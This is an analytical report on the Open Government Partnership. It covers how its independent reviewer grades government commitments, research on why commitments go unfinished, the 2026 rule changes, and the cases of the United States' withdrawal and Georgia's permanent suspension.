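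Ireland's previous plan, for 2021 to 2023, shows why it is useful to grade completion and results separately. The Open Government Partnership's *Ireland Results Report 2021–2023* (2024) found that the government completed or substantially completed four of its five commitments, but only one had early results and none had significant ones. The Open Government Partnership attributed the limited results to the design of the commitments. Three of them promised reviews of ethics law, freedom of information and how local authorities work with their communities, but none of the three included a promise to act on the recommendations.

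The UK's record for the same years is similar. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom Results Report 2021-2023* (2024) found that the UK completed or substantially completed all nine of its commitments, five of which had early results and one of which had significant ones. Commitments can also produce early results before they are substantially complete. At least one did in Colombia's 2023–2025 plan, where 20 commitments had early results but only 19 were at least substantially complete.

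The ambition grade is a forecast, and it can be wrong about a single commitment. In Ireland's 2023–2025 plan, the IRM saw substantial potential only in a promise to introduce a new ethics law, a reform that had already failed once in parliament. Yet the published summary of results begins with access to datasets and does not mention the ethics law. The forecast is more reliable across many plans. Falla Lopez found that a plan in which every commitment was ambitious had, on average, 33% more strong early results than a plan with no ambitious commitments, after allowing for other differences between countries. Ambition predicted early results better than any other factor he tested.

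The Open Government Partnership has changed how it grades commitments several times, usually because an earlier version rewarded the wrong thing. After the first large round of plans in 2012, reviewers found that more than half of the commitments would make little difference even if governments kept them. Many were website redesigns, and governments had finished some of the commitments before the plans began. The Steering Committee then told the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) to measure ambition.

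The IRM later began awarding stars to commitments that were specific, relevant, at least moderately ambitious and substantially complete. From 2015, only commitments that could transform normal practice qualified. The share of commitments with this top grade then fell, possibly because reviewers had become more careful about giving it. In 2021 the IRM replaced the four-point ambition scale. A decline in measured ambition could therefore reflect stricter reviewers as well as more cautious governments.

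The IRM stops assessing a commitment if it is too vague to verify, so a government may avoid a poor completion grade by writing a commitment that nobody can check. This was a bigger problem in the early years, and by 2021 about 96% of commitments were verifiable.

### How much members complete

*Open Government Partnership (OGP) by the Numbers* gave the first results in June 2014. Foti, who directed the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), analysed 978 commitments from 43 countries and reported that after one year governments had completed 28% of them and had at least substantially completed 51%. Reviewers found no evidence of progress on 17%. Foti warned that the figures understated completion because many plans ran for longer than a year and some commitments were not yet due.

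Later figures cover whole plans. In data up to 2017, governments had fully completed about a third of their commitments by the end of the plan. Falla Lopez examined nearly 200 national plans from 2012 to 2020 and found that about two-thirds of commitments were at least substantially complete. Governments therefore appear to finish about a third of their commitments, mostly complete another third, and make limited or no progress on the rest.

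About one commitment in five led to a strong early result. Falla Lopez considers this a significant undercount, because the IRM looks only at changes during the plan and many reforms take years to have an effect. The IRM does not normally check again after its review, so its findings usually can't confirm whether later effects appeared.

During the Partnership's first decade, the share of commitments at least substantially complete stayed about the same, as did the share with strong early results. The share of ambitious commitments fell from 55% in the middle of the decade to just over 40%, with no apparent gain in completion, although the decline was not statistically significant.

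The two-thirds figure seems to be the most recent for the whole Partnership. The IRM's accountability report for 2025/26 counts publications and meetings but gives no overall completion rate. Results for individual countries still appear, but the high scores of Ireland and the UK are not representative of the rest, because richer members complete more of their commitments than poorer ones.

### What the reviewer can and cannot do

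The IRM's main power is to publish. It grades every country on the same scale and releases the data, so journalists and campaigners can compare governments. It does not rank countries itself, because its founding rules discourage this, but Foti suggested that another organisation could rank them.

The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) can also recommend changes. In 2014, a subcommittee of the Steering Committee asked the IRM to put five key recommendations in each report and required governments to respond to them in their next plan. Falla Lopez checked 67 plans from 2017 to 2019 and found that members had carried out about half of the recommendations on average, though some had carried out all of them and others none. He took the average as a sign that the IRM influences governments.

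That is plausible, but the figures don't separate out changes that governments would have made anyway. Plans that followed every recommendation were about 25% more ambitious than plans that followed none. Here too, Falla Lopez cautions that other factors may explain the link. A government keen on reform is likely both to take advice and to make ambitious promises.

The IRM cannot make a government keep a commitment or answer questions. Researchers first look for evidence on the country's official website. If they find none, they must try to reach the responsible official at least twice, using two different methods, such as email and telephone. After that, they may record that no evidence is available. This grade can mean that the government did nothing, or that it acted but no official replied to the researchers.

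The IRM's findings can still lead to formal consequences, including loss of membership, but a subcommittee of the Steering Committee decides whether to act. The IRM reports when a government has made no progress on any of its commitments or has failed to meet the minimum rules for involving civil society. The progress test is very easy to pass, since a government with 20 commitments needs to make some progress on only one of them.

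### The 2026 framework and the pause in reviews

On 4 February 2026 the Open Government Partnership's Steering Committee approved the new rules set out in *Updating OGP's Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose* (2026). Members no longer have to write a plan. They can submit commitments at any time, either one by one, in batches or as a traditional plan. Each commitment needs start and end dates and can last one to six years. To stay active, a country must not go more than 12 months without a commitment under way.

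The Partnership made the change in response to complaints from governments and civil society groups that its timetable often clashed with elections and budgets, and that the process rewarded paperwork over strategy. For example, a finance ministry that sets its budget in the autumn cannot sensibly promise money in a plan due in June. Under the new rules, it can wait until it has set its budget.

Flexible dates make follow-through harder to measure. Members can extend, change or drop commitments if their national forum agrees. This consent is a safeguard, though its value depends on how independent and well informed the forum's civil society members are. Moving a deadline can inflate a completion rate, as withdrawing a commitment already could. And when commitments start and end at different times, there is no obvious date for calculating a country's rate, let alone one for the whole Partnership.

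The IRM had built its reports around fixed plans, so it needed a new method. While it develops one, it has paused reviews of plans submitted after 4 February 2026, along with the briefs it used to write before drafting began. It still publishes midterm and final assessments, and advises governments that ask. New reviews for Malawi and Nigeria appeared in October and November 2026, presumably because those governments had submitted their plans before the cut-off.

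Latvia and the UK may be among the countries affected. Latvia's government approved a plan for 2026–2027 on 10 March 2026, according to CAL's *Latvia's Sixth Open Government Action Plan approved* (2026). The UK began work on its next plan early in the year.

The Open Government Partnership maintains that the pause is "a shift in how accountability is delivered, not a retreat from it". In its *FAQs on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026), it describes the pause as temporary and notes that governments must still involve civil society and keep at least one commitment active. The Irish case suggests that the loss may be smaller than it looks, because the review of Ireland's plan came out about a year after the plan began, too late to influence much of the work.

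Under the 2025 manual, however, the IRM's review of a new plan checks whether the government invited suggestions and explained what it did with them. The final assessment does not cover these points, so unless the new method does, nobody may ever formally grade how governments drafted the plans they submitted during the pause. The Partnership also gave all members a clean slate in February 2026 by cancelling earlier findings that some had broken its procedures.

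The revision has taken longer than planned. In February the Partnership expected the IRM to finish consulting and get its new approach approved by the end of June. At the end of July, the IRM had yet to consult the wider membership on a draft. The experts panel and the Steering Committee must both approve the result, and a Steering Committee task force discusses the proposals first, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Action Framework Task Force ToRs* (2026). Governments thus have a say in what their reviewer will examine and how often.

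### Partner or inspector

In the IRM's latest accountability report, an official from a member government in Africa or the Middle East says approvingly that "the IRM is not police, it's a partner", and that it wants governments to succeed and isn't waiting to catch them out. The IRM evidently regards this as praise, since it chose to publish the remark, but campaigners who want governments held to account might find it worrying.

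There is a good case for the IRM acting as a partner to governments rather than only grading them. It cannot demand documents, so it depends on officials who are willing to talk. Its recommendations have no effect unless someone in a ministry adopts them. And if a commitment has stalled because of confusion or lack of money, as often happens, practical help may do more than a bad grade. In May 2025, IRM staff visited North Macedonia, presented their review of its plan to the national forum, and led a discussion of what was blocking the most promising commitments and what resources might help.

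A reviewer who wants to keep a government's cooperation may hesitate to criticise it. The manual asks for reports that are diplomatic and constructive as well as neutral, and a minister can easily ignore a polite account of a failure. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn inspection into a formality, and a friendly reviewer makes this easier.

The IRM also risks having to assess commitments that it helped to shape, like an accountant who audits books they helped to prepare. At a workshop in Nairobi, its staff helped justice officials from several African countries design commitments, and Ghana, Sierra Leone and Morocco now intend to use the guidance.

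The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) has shifted its emphasis from accountability towards partnership over time. In 2014 Foti described its primary role as accountability and said that it could also serve as a learning tool. In 2020 the IRM made its approach simpler, better timed and more collaborative. The experts panel seems aware that closer partnership could weaken the IRM's independence and accountability function, and in the 2025/26 report it called both critical to the IRM's credibility.

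It is hard to tell whether the softer approach works better. Falla Lopez's data end in 2020, before the revised method could have had much effect, and completion rates were flat under the earlier approach too. A fair test would compare how well governments followed through before and after 2020 on the same scale, but the IRM has since changed its ambition grades and is now revising its method again.

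One remedy would be for the Support Unit, which already advises governments, to take over the workshops on designing commitments, leaving the IRM to grade the commitments. But the IRM's advice is useful largely because its staff have read so many plans and seen which ones failed.

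## Why Open Government Partnership commitments go unfinished

In *Looking Back*, a January 2016 blog post for the Open Government Partnership, IRM director Foti listed the ways he had seen commitments fail. He called the list "decidedly unscientific". A few commitments in plans for 2013–2015 had start dates in 2017, and some agencies did not know that their government had assigned them a commitment.

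The following year Falla turned the list into a more systematic study. He took the 231 commitments that governments had not started, or had formally withdrawn, by the midpoint of their plans, read the IRM's reports for the reasons, and sorted those reasons into 17 causes in five groups.

### The reasons reviewers recorded

| Group | Share of commitments affected | Specific causes |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About a third | Too little money or staff; too little technical skill |
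| Form | About a third | Text too vague to show progress; dependence on another unfinished commitment |
| Institutions and coordination | About a third | Agency has no mandate; no agency is responsible; agencies fail to work together; agency is unaware of its task; lead agency cannot compel the others |
| Relevance | About a quarter | Conflicts with existing law or needs a new one; repeats work already done or under way; does not suit the country |
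| Political support and transition | About a quarter | Not a priority for senior politicians; threatens people in power; new administration; new lead agency or staff; civil society partners refuse to take part |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many commitments had several problems. Lack of money was the most common single cause, and Falla's main finding was that capacity is the biggest obstacle. But capacity was only slightly ahead of form and institutions, and the order depends partly on how he grouped the causes. For example, he counted an agency never hearing about its commitment as an institutional problem, but it may also be a sign that nobody senior cared.

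One commitment from Ghana shows how hard it can be to sort unfinished commitments by cause. *Pathways of Change*, a chapter of Piotrowski and colleagues' book on the Partnership, describes the case. The government promised a committee of officials, civil society representatives and independent professionals to follow up on audit reports, and planned to create it by amending the Financial Administration Act. It never started the work. The IRM's researcher pointed out that the government should have chosen the Audit Service Act instead. Ghana also had a history of leaving audit procedures unused. A coder could reasonably attribute the failure to the need for new legislation, weak technical capacity or politicians' lack of interest.

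Problems of form had largely disappeared from the most recent plans in Falla's data, but problems with capacity and coordination remained.

The failures were also concentrated in a few countries. Ten of the 58 countries in the data accounted for 120 of the 231 commitments, or 52%, while 34 had left fewer than 10% of their commitments unstarted. The ranking of causes therefore describes a small group of struggling members better than the typical member. When Falla repeated the count without the two most extreme cases, El Salvador and Macedonia, lack of capacity was still the most common reason.

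A bigger weakness is that, for 105 of the 231 commitments, the IRM's reports contained too little information for Falla to identify any cause. The "third" that lacked capacity is therefore probably about 42 of the remaining 126. The true share of all 231 could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the other 105 lacked capacity, to 64%, if all of them did. The gaps are probably not random. Falla notes that many of the unfulfilled commitments needed legislation, and that the reports seldom include the reason a law did not pass, so his figures may understate political causes.

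Falla also lacked time to cover commitments with limited progress, which are much more common. *Pathways of Change* reports that 38% of commitments in the IRM's data up to January 2020 had limited progress and 14% had not started. A project that runs out of money halfway may have different problems from one that never began.

### Whether a budget makes the difference

Falla then compared whole action plans, using regression to estimate how much average completion grades at the midpoint tended to differ between plans with a dedicated budget for carrying out their commitments and plans without one. A commitment scored 2 if the government had not started it, 3 for limited progress, 4 for substantial progress and 5 for completion.

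Across 39 plans, those with a budget scored an average of 0.305 points higher than those without. In a plan with ten commitments, that is equivalent to three of them each moving up one grade. The standard error was 0.114, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.54 points. It is probably real but might be very small. The adjusted R-squared was 0.138, so having a budget accounted for about 14% of the variation between plans, and many governments with a budget still completed little.

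Falla also tested whether completion was linked to having a regular forum with civil society, having the president's or prime minister's office help lead the plan, or changing leaders while the plan was running. None of these had a statistically significant link, but with so few plans, this is weak evidence that they make no difference. The estimate for forums was −0.020 with a standard error of 0.132, which is compatible with a benefit of nearly 0.25 points, not far below the estimate for budgets.

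The budget finding has its own problems. The IRM does not formally track funding, so its staff searched the midterm reports for mentions of it and found usable information on only 40 plans. Falla dropped one of these, Moldova's second plan, as an outlier. The measure is a yes or no, so a token sum counts the same as full funding.

Falla's sample also includes commitments that governments had copied from other strategies already in the budget. Governments would probably have carried out many of these anyway. If so, a budget may partly be a sign that the government had already decided to act, and funding an unfunded plan might not raise its completion as much as the regression suggests. To separate the effect of funding from the effect of that earlier decision, a researcher would need something closer to an experiment, such as a donor that funded some plans but not similar ones. The sample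 does support the narrower claim that funded plans tended to be further along.

### Serbia and Estonia

Falla looked more closely at two plans for 2014–2016 that did well, one without funding and one with it.

By the midpoint of its first plan, Serbia's government had fully or substantially carried out eight of the 13 commitments, or 62%, compared with an average of about 50% for countries' first plans. It did so with little or no money for any of them. The work had also stalled when the government split the ministry in charge into two after the March 2014 elections. The new lead ministry, for public administration and local government, could not compel other agencies to act and had too few staff to coordinate them.

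The most likely explanation is that the prime minister, Aleksandar Vučić, wanted much of what was in the plan. His priorities were fighting corruption and joining the European Union, and many of the commitments served one or the other. He also chaired the body responsible for the national anti-corruption strategy. Serbia's IRM researchers thought that EU accession raised expectations and pressed officials to conform. That pressure came from outside the Partnership, so Serbia's record may be better evidence about the appeal of EU membership than about voluntary commitments.

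Estonia's second plan did better still, with 19 of 23 commitments fully or substantially carried out by the midpoint. Most were already part of other strategies and had money from the state budget or EU funds. In September 2014, Estonia set up a council to oversee the plan, made up of six senior officials and seven non-government members elected by their peers. It met every quarter to review progress, set clearer milestones and deal with problems. Attendance was uneven, but the IRM's researcher credited the council with improving coordination.

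The council may help to explain why Estonia improved on its first plan, when about 60% of commitments had reached the same stage by the midpoint. But it also made the plan easier to complete by giving the government less to do. The plan's wording was ambiguous, so the council decided that the government could meet several commitments by improving a single website that displays draft laws. This may have been a sensible use of limited staff time.

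Falla presents the two countries as illustrations and warns against generalising from them. Because both plans succeeded, they can't show how often a keen prime minister or a council that meets quarterly fails to help. A plan that had money and still stalled would have been a useful third case.

### What predicted success across more plans

In 2021 Falla Lopez tested a wider set of factors on up to 174 plans from 74 countries. He measured completion as the share of commitments that were at least substantially complete when each plan ended. He also tried to account for a government's general enthusiasm, using its financial contributions to the Partnership and whether it sat on the Steering Committee.

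| Factor | Falla, 2017: 39 plans at midpoint | Falla Lopez, 2021: up to 174 plans at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated budget | Higher completion | Not tested |
| Regular forum with civil society | No clear link | Completion 10 percentage points higher |
| Change of leader | No clear link | No clear link |
| Involvement of the leader's office | No clear link | Lower completion, on weak evidence |
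| OECD membership, a rough sign of wealth | Not tested | Completion nearly 15 points higher |

The studies conflict most clearly on forums. The later result deserves more weight because it comes from a much larger sample. The link was even stronger, at 14 points, when Falla Lopez counted only fully complete commitments. A forum might help by letting campaigners ask why a milestone is late, as Estonia's council did. Governments that intend to keep their promises may also be the ones willing to discuss them every few months. Falla Lopez says his analysis cannot establish causes. The Open Government Partnership's *OGP Works*, a summary for a wider audience, is less careful and says the research "validates the OGP model".

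Both studies found that a change of leader made no clear difference, which is surprising given how often reviewers mention elections. A new government may drop some commitments and revive others. The negative result for the leader's office is harder to interpret, partly because Falla looked at whether the office helped to lead the plan, while Falla Lopez looked at whether it took part in drafting it. Falla Lopez suggests that a leader's office is more exposed to political upheaval than an ordinary ministry. Serbia shows that a committed leader can still help, so it may work best for the leader to back the plan while a more stable ministry runs it.

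The result for wealth fits the earlier finding about money but doesn't confirm it, because OECD members also tend to have more professional civil services. Falla Lopez tried to add measures of merit-based hiring and political corruption, but both tracked OECD membership so closely that he had to leave them out. His data therefore can't show whether rich countries complete more because they have money or because they are better run. After allowing for other factors, an OECD member in Europe completed nearly 35 points more of its plan than a non-member in Africa.

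Different factors predicted ambition. The share of ambitious commitments was nearly 10 points higher in plans where the government had both explained how it used the public's suggestions and held a regular forum. When Falla Lopez separated the two, only the explanation was significantly linked to ambition. More corrupt countries also had more ambitious plans, presumably because reviewers judge a reform against existing practice, and an ordinary disclosure law is a bigger step for a government that has published nothing.

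Completion predicted early results, though less strongly than ambition did. Holding other factors constant, the rate of strong early results was 22 percentage points higher for a plan with every commitment at least substantially complete than for a plan with none. Involving civil society during implementation was associated with a rate nearly 10 points higher, even after controlling for completion. A change in the agency coordinating the plan had no clear link with completion but was associated with fewer early results. New officials may finish the planned tasks without persuading other departments to use what they have produced.

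### Whether harder commitments fail more often

Falla Lopez found no significant link between how ambitious a plan was and how much of it a government completed. He concluded that governments could aim higher without fear of a worse completion rate. But comparing whole plans can hide differences among their commitments, and he called for research on commitments individually.

The Open Government Partnership's *Ambitions and Realities in OGP Commitments*, a researcher's summary of grant-winning work, covers 33 countries in the first round of Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) reports. It separates the features of each commitment from those of the country that made it. Governments were more likely to complete specific commitments, and less likely to complete those that had high potential impact or did not continue existing policy. Consultation and civil society involvement had no significant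 effect on completion overall, but in countries with large civil society networks, the gap in completion between ambitious and modest commitments disappeared.

Later figures show almost no gap in completion rates between ambitious and modest commitments. *Process effects of multistakeholder institutions* (Berliner, Ingrams and Piotrowski, 2021) covers 781 commitments from plans adopted between 2012 and 2014. By the end of the plans, governments had at least substantially completed 285 of the 423 ambitious commitments (67%) and 243 of the 358 modest ones (68%). Ambitious commitments may take longer to get going, so that an early review finds a gap that later closes. The two studies also cover different countries, and the raw counts don't adjust for differences between them.

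Berliner and colleagues are less optimistic about the same counts. Only 36.5% of the commitments were both ambitious and at least substantially complete. They consider this low because governments choose their own commitments and can pick work that is easy or already under way. Brazil, for example, committed to training officials in a document policy it had already adopted, and finished on time.

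In *Pathways of Change*, the same three researchers also tested whether features of how governments wrote commitments were associated with progress, using 1,077 commitments made between 2011 and 2016. Commitments with clear milestones had roughly 70% higher odds of reaching a better completion grade than those without (coefficient 0.528, standard error 0.114). Neither developing a commitment jointly with civil society nor naming a responsible official made a detectable difference.

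The finding on milestones agrees with the 33-country study. Milestones probably do help, since officials can plan and delegate a task more easily when they know what it is. But some of the association may come from the grading, because reviewers can more easily give credit for progress towards a stated milestone than towards a vague goal. The finding on named officials fits poorly with Falla's recommendation to assign a lead actor to every commitment. However, the estimate is imprecise, and naming an official helps little if that person has no authority over the agencies that must do the work. All the features together explained very little of the variation in progress, so success depends mostly on factors other than how a commitment is worded.

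### Lack of money or lack of will

Berliner and colleagues contrast two explanations for why states break agreements. The managerial view is that most governments mean to comply but lack capacity, coordination or knowledge, so the remedy is money and advice. The other view is that governments act in their own interest and need monitoring and credible enforcement. Falla's headline finding supports the managerial view, and he recommended drawing on a donor-backed trust fund to help countries carry out their commitments.

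However, Falla relies on stated reasons, which he warns may not be the real ones. An official may cite a lack of funds when ministers declined to provide them, or blame an election for delays caused by poor coordination. Officials have an incentive to blame the budget, because doing so embarrasses nobody and may attract a grant, while admitting that a minister opposes the commitment could end their career.

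Even an honest answer may be incomplete, because budgets are political decisions. Foti cited several African countries where funding comes after cabinet approval. If ministers never formally approve the action plan, its commitments may go unfunded. A reviewer could then accurately record "no budget" without recognizing that the missing approval was the cause.

Mexico shows another way a label can mislead. The country hosted the Partnership's 2015 summit, but people involved told Berliner and colleagues that the government lost interest afterwards, and ministries tried to narrow their commitments. Then, from February 2017, investigators published evidence that the government had used spyware against journalists, politicians and activists, including some in the coalition working on the plan. The civil society groups walked out, work on the remaining commitments stalled, and Mexico completed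 fewer than half of the plan's commitments. In Falla's scheme, a coder could accurately file the unfinished commitments under the refusal of civil society partners to take part, but that label would leave out why they refused.

Governments may fail to deliver ambitious commitments because they made them for show, expecting that nobody would check, or because they misjudged the work. *Pathways of Change* also says it is very difficult to tell insincerity from incapacity with certainty, and that most cases probably involve both. South Korea promised to publish every document signed by an official at director-general level or above, an estimated ten million in the first year, and never fully delivered. Piotrowski and colleagues treat this as a miscalculation of the administrative burden.

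Better records would help, but there is little sign that they exist. Cruz Romero (2025), in *Public participation and transparency*, examined the Partnership's data on budgets, public services and inclusion, and reported that large shares of the IRM's assessments were inconclusive or incomplete. A reviewer told that there was no money could ask when the ministry requested it, who refused and what the government funded instead, but the answers would often have to come from the officials who blamed the budget.

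## The United States and Georgia: when a member stops complying

More money and clearer milestones can help a government that still wants to keep its promises, but they are of little use once a government has lost interest in the arrangement, as two members of the Open Government Partnership recently did. The United States withdrew in January 2026, while the Partnership was considering a complaint about US conduct. In April the Partnership permanently suspended Georgia, three years to the day after Georgian civil society groups had filed a complaint.

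### Five American plans

The United States helped found the Partnership in 2011 and wrote five national action plans, the last for 2022 to 2024. It was breaking the Partnership's rules well before it left. A government acts "contrary to process", in the Partnership's terms, when it fails to meet the minimum rules for drafting or carrying out a plan, and the fourth American plan drew this finding twice. In March 2021 the Partnership found that the public had had too little influence on the plan's contents (Open Government Partnership, 2021). In August 2023 it found that the government had failed to keep the required online record or report progress to the public (Open Government Partnership, 2023).

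The government fell short again when it drafted the fifth plan under President Biden. It avoided a third finding because the standards were new and members had a 24-month grace period (Open Government Partnership, 2024).

These failures had very few consequences for the United States. Member governments elected it to the Steering Committee in March 2023. In *OGP nations elect USA to OGP Steering Committee*, the open government campaigner Alexander Howard (2023) attributed this partly to a lack of press coverage. After the August finding, the Partnership chose not to open a procedural review, its formal inquiry into rule-breaking.

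Criticism had some effect on officials who were willing to listen. In September 2023 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, opened an Open Government Secretariat with a budget of $1 million a year. The new staff found very few named contacts for the plan's 70 sub-commitments, and often had to tell officials about the commitments they were supposed to be leading. In 2024, following a recommendation from the IRM, the GSA set up a 15-member advisory committee, with 11 members from outside the federal government.

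### A high score and what became of it

The Independent Reporting Mechanism's *Results Report* (December 2025) found that the government had completed or substantially completed 31 of the fifth plan's 36 commitments. That is 86%, well above the two-thirds typical of members. Twenty-two commitments had moderate early results and none had significant ones.

The IRM attributed the high completion rate largely to the choice of commitments. Many reflected the Biden administration's existing priorities, were already required or were part of work already under way. The government had finished one of them, a standard way for researchers to apply for confidential federal data, before it adopted the plan. The IRM saw substantial potential in only four of the 36 commitments.

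The IRM had also judged 12 commitments too vague to verify as written. The Secretariat then defined specific tasks for them partway through the plan, and the IRM eventually graded eight of the 12 as at least substantially complete. Setting milestones late is better than having none, but it lets a government decide what counts as success after some of the work is done.

Daniel Schuman (2025), in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, complained that the objectives were mostly tasks the government had already set itself, which he thought undermined the purpose of the Partnership. He was not a neutral observer, because he had chaired the advisory committee, which the Trump administration abolished in February 2025. But the IRM explains the score in much the same way.

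Schuman also pointed out that the next administration had rolled back what the plan achieved. The record of individual commitments is more mixed:

| Commitment | Potential | Completion | Early results | After the plan ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of police misconduct | Modest | Complete | Moderate | President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and the Justice Department deleted it |
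| Anti-corruption strategy, including a register of company owners | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | The Treasury announced that it would stop enforcing some of the ownership rules, and expects to delete American companies' data |
| Public access to federally funded research | Substantial | Complete | Moderate | The website that collected agencies' plans went offline, but some agencies continued the work |
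| Freedom of information | Modest | Substantial | Moderate | The Justice Department upgraded a search tool, but had not published promised standards by June 2025 |

The IRM graded completion as of December 2024, so the police database still counts as complete even though it no longer exists. Only federal agencies could ever use it.

The Independent Reporting Mechanism blamed the reversals partly on weak legal safeguards. That explanation fits the database, since a president can revoke an executive order without anyone's approval. It fits the ownership register less well, because Congress had passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners. A law offers limited protection when the government that made the promise also enforces the law.

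### How the Response Policy works

The Partnership has a separate procedure, the Response Policy, for members accused of acting against its principles. At its 2013 summit in London, civil society groups demanded that it deal with governments that were restricting them, according to *OGP Develops Strategies Dealing With Deviancy* (2015). The Steering Committee adopted the policy in 2014.

The Open Government Partnership's current *Policy on Upholding the Values and Principles of OGP* (2017) reserves the procedure for "egregious and blatant disregard" of those values, such as new restrictions on campaign groups, the press or access to information. A Steering Committee member, an international partner organisation or a group that has taken part in the Partnership in the country concerned can file a complaint, but a private individual cannot.

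The Support Unit first checks whether the complaint is eligible. One condition is that neither the IRM nor a procedural review can or will deal with the problem, so an ordinary broken commitment does not qualify. The two co-chairs of the Steering Committee's Criteria and Standards Subcommittee then oversee a review of the merits and invite the government to reply. The subcommittee adopts the findings by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. If the vote fails, the case closes.

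If the subcommittee upholds the complaint, Stage One begins with diplomacy, technical help and a work plan, and generally lasts six months to two years. If the government still has not dealt with the problem, the full Steering Committee can move to Stage Two, in which it invites the country's leaders to a special session or suspends the country. A suspended country cannot vote in Steering Committee elections, can attend events only as an observer, and is listed as suspended on the Partnership's website. If the country does not respond adequately, the suspension becomes permanent.

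Permanent suspension is the heaviest penalty available, and a government can impose almost the same thing on itself by leaving.

### The complaint against the United States

On 21 March 2025, eleven American civil society groups asked the Partnership to put the United States under review immediately, and to suspend it at the end of the year if the government again failed to write a meaningful plan with the public. Their letter cited the reversals on police misconduct and company ownership, and the dismissal of 18 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. The groups warned that a process lasting years would be useless, because authoritarian governments are weakest while they are still consolidating power. Eyakuze (2025), the Partnership's chief executive, later forwarded the letter to the US government.

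The Open Government Partnership (2025) replied on 15 April that its co-chairs had discussed both requests and preferred to use the existing procedures. It had never placed a country under review or suspended one outside those procedures, and it wanted to treat all members alike. It asked the groups for a more detailed list of the government's actions, with evidence.

In an addendum filed on 1 July, Howard and Schuman reported that CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, had put the United States on its watchlist of countries where civic freedoms were under threat. They also reported that the administration had fired or reassigned the Secretariat's staff.

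The United States sat on the subcommittee that would judge the case, but it would take no part in discussions or decisions about itself, according to the minutes of the Open Government Partnership's *Civil Society Steering Committee Monthly Call* (2025). On 13 August Eyakuze notified the government that the complaint was eligible and gave it until 1 December to respond. In November the Partnership was still looking for a consultant to help review the merits (Mercado, *Call for Consultant*, 2025). The timeline on the Partnership's *Response Policy Case* page for the United States lists no reply from the government before it withdrew.

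In December, Howard predicted that the consultant would report the following summer and that member governments would then shelve the findings for fear of American tariffs or sanctions. The United States left before his prediction could be tested.

### The withdrawal

The General Services Administration (2026) announced the immediate withdrawal in a letter dated 15 January and gave four reasons. It denied that any international body or unelected group had authority to judge the elected American government. It objected to "divisive ideological agendas", under which it listed racial identity politics, LGBTQ+ advocacy, feminism and climate alarmism. It called the Partnership ineffective, a platform on which governments "project the illusion of reform". It also said that more than $5.6 million of public money had brought Americans no significant benefit.

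The Open Government Partnership (2026) replied on 26 January that participation had always been optional, that governments define their own commitments and that it has no authority over national policy. This answers the claim that the Partnership could dictate policy, but it does not fully answer the objection to being judged, since the IRM does judge governments and the review would have done so too.

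The charge of ineffectiveness has more substance, although the American government was poorly placed to make it. Howard, a critic of the administration, had argued that lenient IRM reports helped earlier American governments to "openwash", or look more open than they were. The $5.6 million over 14 years comes to about $400,000 a year, which is trivial in a federal budget.

The letter did not mention the pending complaint. The complaint may have hastened the decision, but the administration might well have left anyway. The Open Government Partnership noted in its public statement that the administration had already withdrawn from 66 other international organisations.

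On 3 February Eyakuze (2026) told the American groups that their case was closed because the Response Policy applies only to participating countries. The Partnership never ruled on the merits. Howard's website took the exit as proof that the voluntary approach to federal transparency was dead under this administration. E Pluribus Unum's *Embracing illiberalism, Trump administration withdraws from global Open Government Partnership* (2026) leaves the task of securing transparency to Congress, the courts, the press and watchdog groups. The White House still turned to voluntary promises that September, in an accord on AI.

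### Georgia's three-year case

Georgia joined the Partnership in 2011 and co-chaired it in 2017–2018. In February 2023, its parliament took up two bills aimed at organisations with foreign funding. Nine civil society groups filed a complaint that April, although the government had already agreed to drop the legislation. In February 2024, the subcommittee found evidence for the main concerns, including restricted access to information and the foreign influence bill.

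The government brought the bill back in April 2024. The subcommittee approved its Stage One recommendations in early May, and parliament adopted the law on 28 May, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Georgia Action Plan Review 2023-2025*. Civil society groups then left the national council that oversaw Georgia's action plan. In comments the Open Government Partnership (2024) published, the government defended the law as a way to make campaign groups' finances transparent and said it was entirely separate from Georgia's work in the Partnership.

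That defence is only superficially plausible. The Partnership also promotes financial disclosure, but it had concluded that the law stigmatised the campaign groups the Partnership depends on and hindered their work.

The Open Government Partnership's Steering Committee temporarily suspended Georgia on 14 October 2024, about three weeks before the original deadline for action. The government had asked for more time, and the Partnership said the suspension would also provide that. Georgia could return if it withdrew the offending laws and protected free expression, assembly and the safety of civil society groups. It had until the end of March 2025 to submit a work plan and until the end of that year to carry it out.

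Georgia sent no plan. The Partnership wrote again in May and November 2025, and Eyakuze (2026) later confirmed that it had received no formal response. Meanwhile, Georgia's parliament adopted a Foreign Agents Registration Act in April 2025 and required official approval for grants from abroad. The subcommittee had nothing from the government to assess, so it relied mainly on a European Commission report, which warned that the new laws threatened "the very survival of independent civil society". The Open Government Partnership's *Criteria & Standards (C&S) Subcommittee Assessment of Compliance with Steering Committee Resolution* (2026) recommended permanent exclusion, and the Steering Committee agreed on 13 April 2026.

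| Step | Georgia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint | 13 April 2023 | 1 July 2025, after a first letter on 21 March |
| Support Unit finds it eligible | 5 May 2023 | 13 August 2025 |
| Government replies | 8 August 2023 | No reply listed |
| Subcommittee issues findings | 16 February 2024 | Never reached |
| Temporary suspension | 14 October 2024 | Never reached |
| End of membership | 13 April 2026, by exclusion | 15 January 2026, by withdrawal |

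The dates only weakly support the suspicion that the Partnership went easy on the United States, a powerful founder. The eligibility check took about twice as long for the United States as for Georgia, but the procedure was slow for both. The subcommittee needed ten months to issue findings on Georgia, and the United States withdrew six and a half months after the formal complaint against it, so even at Georgia's pace the review would not have finished before the United States left.

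So far, exclusion has not improved conditions in Georgia. The government kept the laws that the Partnership had asked it to withdraw and added more, and the Partnership has no further penalty to threaten it with. To return, Georgia must meet the ordinary entry requirements, which include a check on its respect for the Partnership's values, and win the Steering Committee's approval.

### Whether exclusion or exit has a cost

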